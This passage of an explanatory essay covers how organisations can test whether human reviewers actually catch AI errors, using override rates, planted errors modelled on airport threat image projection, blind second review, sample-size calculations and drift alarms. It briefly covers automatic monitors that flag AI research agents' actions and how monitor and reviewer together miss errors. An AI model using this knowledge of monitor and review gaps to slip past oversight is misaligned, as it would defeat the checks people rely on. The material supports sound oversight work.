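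The fatal Uber crash in Tempe shows how this happens. The operator was at fault for not watching the road, but investigators also criticised Uber's poor supervision. In 2019 prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Office work can put a reviewer in a worse position, because the records may make her look at fault for errors she had no chance to find. Suppose a caseworker must approve 100 AI decisions in a seven-hour day, and a proper check takes 15 minutes, so she can check only 28. If five of the 100 decisions are wrong, on average more than three of those will go out unchecked, however careful she is. When one of them seriously harms a claimant, the record shows that she approved it and how long she spent on it, but not that 99 other decisions were waiting that day. The error will look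 obvious to an investigator who has hours to study that one file.

The EDPS warns organisations not to use a human reviewer to deflect responsibility for the system's decisions. To prevent this, an organisation can record what information the reviewer had, how many cases she had to handle and what she was allowed to change. She is then responsible for the errors she could have caught, while the organisation is responsible for those that nobody in her position could have. The law firm DLA Piper also advises organisations to record and analyse overrides, so that patterns of disagreement lead to corrections in the system. This is good advice as long as managers don't use the same records to rank staff by how often they disagree with the AI, which would again penalise them for overriding it.

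A simpler measure would be to give the caseworker a "not reviewed" button. Most review software lets her only approve or override, so a decision she had no time to read goes out as approved. If she had the third option, 72 of her 100 daily decisions would be marked "not reviewed", and her managers would have to hire more reviewers or tell claimants that a machine had decided.

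## Checking in operation whether human review works

A "not reviewed" button shows managers which decisions nobody read, but not whether reviewers catch the errors in those they do read. Organisations usually have the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers override the AI. This rate is easy to collect, but it can't show that review works.

### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose that two benefits offices use an AI to grant or refuse claims, and that it gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong. In both offices, reviewers override 5% of its decisions. (These numbers are invented.)

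| Per 1,000 claims | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors that reviewers correct | 45 | 0 |
| Right answers that reviewers change to wrong ones | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions that go out | 10 | 100 |

Reviewers in the first office remove most of the AI's errors. Those in the second catch none and double the number of wrong decisions.

The override rate does set a ceiling. Reviewers can't correct more errors than they make overrides, so

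$$\text{share of errors caught} \;\le\; \frac{\text{override rate}}{\text{AI's error rate}}.$$

If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers override it in 1%, they catch at most one error in five. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) holds that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. That is fair over a long period, but if the AI errs once in 100 cases, there is about a 60% chance that a run of 50 contains no errors. The override rate can therefore be low enough to show that review is failing, but it can never prove that review is working.

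The few published override rates are hard to interpret. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies, four of which reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A rate of 38% could come from attentive clinicians, a poor AI or a habit of dismissing alerts. To identify the cause, a hospital needs to know which of the AI's answers were wrong.

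### Planted errors in airport baggage

An organisation can know in advance where some errors are if it inserts them into the cases under review. Many airports do something similar, because a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses the alarm button, a message shows whether the software inserted a threat. If it did, the screener must inspect the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff examine the bag further.

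Under EU rules, baggage screeners who find too few projected threat images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The images also give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, and make threats less rare. People miss more targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

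*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether the scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. It compares scores from 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through. When a screener's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the item in a covert test were nearly 1.5 times as high. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests but a larger share of the planted images, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real threats.

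Some planted threat images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. They judged 65% unrealistic when the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, such as a gun lying on a small purse, but 8% when it was inside a bag. A screener who learns to spot bad editing will score well on planted images without getting better at finding bombs.

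It is less clear whether planting images makes screeners better at finding real threats. Scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the screeners may have improved through training or come to recognise the images. The airport also planted threats in only about 3% of bags, close to the rate at which people in the laboratory did badly. Neither study compared screeners who saw planted images with screeners who did not. The airport evidence therefore gives more support for using planted errors to measure vigilance than to improve it. These screeners were also searching images themselves, whereas someone reviewing an AI's answer may have to resist a persuasive explanation as well.

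### Planting errors in an AI's output

A benefits office could adapt the method like this:

1. Collect closed claims whose right answer is known, including some that the AI once got wrong.
2. Put an error into the AI's draft for some of them, and leave the others correct.
3. Mix both kinds into the normal queue, so that they make up a few per cent of it.
4. Block the result before it reaches a claimant or changes a payment, then show the reviewer what the error was.
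5. Record how many errors reviewers caught and how many correct drafts they wrongly changed.
6. Replace the cases regularly.

The correct drafts matter because a reviewer who overrides everything would catch every planted error. The airport data lacked such a check. The system recorded how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of these rejections were not false alarms, because the bags contained too much liquid or still had electronics in them.

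Making errors of the right difficulty takes work. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes how researchers put 100 errors into scientific papers to test whether AI reviewers would find them. The first errors were so easy that the AI models found them immediately. The researchers made better ones by deleting text, so that the reviewer had to notice that something was missing. A benefits office could do the same by removing a landlord's letter from the evidence that the AI presents. The office should also include the rare, serious failures it most fears in its tests, because reviewers who catch wrong dates may still miss a payment stopped for the wrong person.

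Where an automatic check decides which cases reach a person, the error should go in before that check. If the check passes on 80% of errors and reviewers catch 60% of those, the two together catch only 48%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring this combined rate for AI agents that do research inside AI companies. It notes that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the automatic monitors flag. (Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested hired testers instead.)

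### How many planted errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has an observed catch rate of 80%. The true rate is much less certain. A standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for their detection rate runs from 58% to 92%, so they may be missing as few as 8% of errors or as many as 42%.

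A manager who retrained everyone scoring below 16 would make many mistakes, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors on average would fall below that mark 37% of the time by chance.

To tell a catch rate of 80% from one of 60%, for instance before and after a change of display, the office needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

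planted errors in each period. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Comparing one reviewer with a fixed standard of 60% takes fewer, a little over 40.

If a caseworker reviews 40 decisions a day and 2% contain planted errors, she will see 80 of them in 100 working days. Comparing her with her colleagues takes even longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. They recommend at least 0.8 where scores affect someone's job. Reaching 0.8 took 214 images on average, and 324 by the end of the study, when most screeners scored so high that the test hardly separated them. An office should therefore assess the team before it assesses individuals. If 40 caseworkers each review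 20 planted errors, the office has 800 results, enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about three percentage points.

Waiting for the AI's own mistakes is far slower when they are rare. Suppose a serious failure occurs five times in 10,000 decisions. The caseworker would see one every 50 working days, so 80 would take her 18 years. An office that pooled the decisions of all its staff would still need 160,000 to get 80 failures, and it would have to find every one, including those the reviewers missed. If it rechecked only 2% of decisions, it would need eight million decisions, and the supplier would have replaced the AI many times before the office reached that number.

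### What to measure besides planted errors

**Blind second review.** Planted errors may differ from the AI's real mistakes. To study the real ones, the office can ask another caseworker to decide a sample of claims again without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Sampling overrides and accepted answers separately is more efficient than drawing one random sample.

Suppose that an office makes 10,000 decisions a month, including 500 overrides. Second reviewers recheck 100 of the overrides and find 60 right. They also recheck 400 accepted answers and find 12 wrong. Scaled up to the whole month:

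| | Calculation | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that reviewers corrected | 60% of 500 | 300 |
| Right answers that reviewers spoiled | 40% of 500 | 200 |
| Errors that reviewers missed | 3% of 9,500 | 285 |

The AI made about 585 errors, and reviewers caught 300 of them, or 51%. They also changed 200 right answers to wrong ones, so the net gain from review was only 100 correct decisions in 10,000. The catch rate is uncertain because 12 wrong answers in 400 is compatible with a true share between 1.7% and 5.2%. That range alone puts the catch rate anywhere from 38% to 65%.

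The second reviewer also makes mistakes. If she gets 3% of simple claims wrong, her errors could account for all 12 disagreements, so a third person should settle each one using the full file. Both reviewers may miss the same thing, in which case the AI and the first reviewer look more accurate than they are.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests periodically testing how many planted faults reviewers catch without AI help, which the office can compare with their results in ordinary work. A caseworker who finds 80% of the faults unaided but only 40% when the file includes an AI draft has the skill to review but isn't using it. If she finds 40% both ways, she needs training.

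Review time is more useful when compared with the length of the file, or with the time a second reviewer took to decide the same claim from scratch. An average is of little use on its own because some cases need ten seconds and others an hour. Someone who spends four minutes on every claim, whether the file has three pages or sixty, probably isn't reading the long files.

Review time is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that it was done well. A shorter review isn't necessarily worse, since the improved display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested saved time without clearly changing accuracy. Long reviews can also miss a fault if none of their checks could reveal it. For agents, delay matters too, because even a careful review is too late if it starts two days after the agent has paid the wrong person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides this delay into the time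 from the agent's action to the automatic flag, from the flag to the human review, and from the review to the repair.

A reviewer who asks for a missing payslip has noticed that the file doesn't settle the question. Reviewers can easily inflate the number of requests they make for further evidence, so the office should check whether they ask when a case needs it. It can remove a necessary document from some planted cases and count how often reviewers ask for it.

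**Errors that come to light later.** For AI-generated research and code, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes recording whether people discovered each defect during review, after review or once the work was in use. A benefits office could do the same cheaply, but its records would include only the errors that someone found. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may stay silent because they don't know how to complain or fear the consequences, so a low number of complaints doesn't prove that few decisions were wrong.

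### What individual reviewers cannot see

Suppose that an AI's error rate gradually doubles from 2% to 4%. A caseworker who reviews 200 claims a week and catches 60% of errors would go from finding about 2.4 errors a week to about 4.8. Even before the change, she would have found five or more in about one week in ten, so finding five would not alarm her. Across 50 caseworkers, the weekly total would rise from about 120 to 240, too large an increase to attribute to chance. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had no such total, and most of them failed to report a much steeper decline.

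The total number of corrections can also mislead, because it may stay level if caseworkers become less attentive as the AI becomes less accurate. The office therefore needs to estimate the AI's error rate from blind review. If it reviews 600 randomly chosen claims a quarter, it should expect 12 AI errors at the old rate and 24 at the doubled rate. An alarm set at 20 errors would go off by chance about one quarter in 50, and would detect the doubling about four times in five.

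A single overall figure can also hide a local failure. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse at one hospital, on one generation of equipment or for one group of patients. A hospital that starts using a new scanner should sample extra cases from it, since a general sample may contain hardly any. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends reassessing a system after software updates, new devices, or changes in its patients or the way staff work. It also recommends making a named person accountable for the system, which matters because nobody would otherwise be responsible for noticing a slow decline.

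### How much of this organisations do

Many organisations rely on reviewers whom nobody seems to have tested. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. In medicine, 32 of the 50 decision-support studies mentioned above reported only technical performance and not how clinicians used the system.

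In November 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) described a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review or its authors, and the original paper has not been traced, so nobody can check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal mechanism.

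Even if the count is right, it doesn't support the article's claim that oversight disappears once the software goes live. A hospital may monitor its AI without describing this in a paper. And if the 12 were a random sample of deployments, about a quarter of all deployments could still have such a mechanism even though none of the 12 did. At least one British hospital trust has checked its AI in use. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how the trust studied disagreements between clinicians and a fracture-detection system.

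### Deciding when to act

An organisation should set its limits before it sees the results, because managers who have already paid for a system will find reasons to excuse a bad score. Research offers little help with the numbers. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists the question of which measures should trigger action among those that researchers still have to answer. But an organisation can work out a minimum catch rate from the harm it is prepared to accept. If the AI is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the organisation tolerates a share $t$ of uncorrected errors, reviewers must catch at least

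$$1 - \frac{t}{e}.$$

If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the organisation allows errors in at most 0.5% of cases after review, reviewers must catch 75% of the AI's errors. If the AI's error rate rises to 4%, they must catch 87.5%, so reviewers who used to catch enough errors may no longer do so, even if they perform as well as before. The organisation should set a separate limit on how often reviewers change correct answers to wrong ones.

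Catching 16 of 20 planted errors doesn't establish a catch rate of at least 75%. With 300 planted errors and the same 80% score, the lower end of the confidence interval would just reach 75%. The office should want a margin above 75%, since airport screeners did better on planted threats than on real ones.

If the catch rate is too low, the other measures help to identify the cause:

| Finding | Likely cause | Action |
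|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find errors unaided but miss them with the AI's answer in view | The display, the order or the workload | Change the display, or give reviewers fewer cases |
| Reviewers miss errors both ways | Lack of skill | Retrain them, and test them again before they return to reviewing |
| The catch rate drops late in a shift | Fatigue | Rotate staff sooner |
| The AI's error rate exceeds its limit, overall or for one type of case | A fault in the AI, or cases it wasn't built for | Return those cases to people until tests show that it is fixed |
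| The catch rate stays too low after these changes, or nobody can measure it | Review is not a dependable safeguard | Stop claiming it as one |

For the last of these, the organisation should judge the system as if nobody checked its answers. If that would be too dangerous, it shouldn't use the system for those cases. *READY or Not* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents in business, treating how well human review works as something to measure or to state openly as an assumption. If the law requires human oversight, an organisation that admits its reviewers miss too much must still find an arrangement that works.

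*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) also suggests looking back at cases where reviewers objected to see whether they could change the outcome, which requires no statistics. If a manager reversed most of their overrides, retraining the reviewers would be pointless.

### Objections to testing reviewers

Staff may reasonably see planted errors as surveillance. Some airports reward or punish screeners for their scores, and an employer could use the same data to get rid of people it dislikes. Given the sample sizes above, most offices can't collect enough planted errors to rank individuals fairly, which is a good argument against using the data this way. An office can publish team results, show individual results only to the person concerned, and tell everyone beforehand that it plants errors and roughly how many. If a job is dangerous enough to justify individual consequences,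 the employer should wait until it has enough results and confirm them with a separate test.

Reviewers may game any measure that affects their careers. They could override every doubtful case, leave files open to lengthen their review times, or warn each other about planted cases. Using several measures together makes this harder, since overriding everything raises the catch rate but also the number of spoiled answers. It also helps to keep the planted cases realistic and replace them regularly. The airport studied by Buser and colleagues replaced at least 10% of its planted images each year, and the researchers advise replacing the easiest ones faster when the average score approaches 90%.

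Planted errors can do harm if they affect real cases. A missed error in a test claim must never stop a real family's benefit, so the system has to block test results from taking effect even when the reviewer misses the error. Test cases must also stay out of real records and the data used to train the AI. For live procedures such as colonoscopy, testing doctors on recordings is safer than showing them false marks during an examination. Planted cases also take up working time, though 2% of a caseload is about ten minutes of an eight-hour day.

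Reviewers may also relax after finding a planted error. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the software added nothing to it. Airports therefore still need covert tests with real objects, which also cover the manual search that follows an alarm. A benefits office could similarly send a complete test claim through the process, from the application to the letter.

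The effect on trust is harder to predict. If an AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the office plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see about twice as many errors as the AI makes. They may become more alert, but they may also reject more correct answers. The office can check for this using the correct drafts it has mixed in. Telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted lets them judge the AI by its own record. The measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue. If the office stops planting errors because reviewers have done well, errors will be as rare as before, and reviewers may start to miss them.
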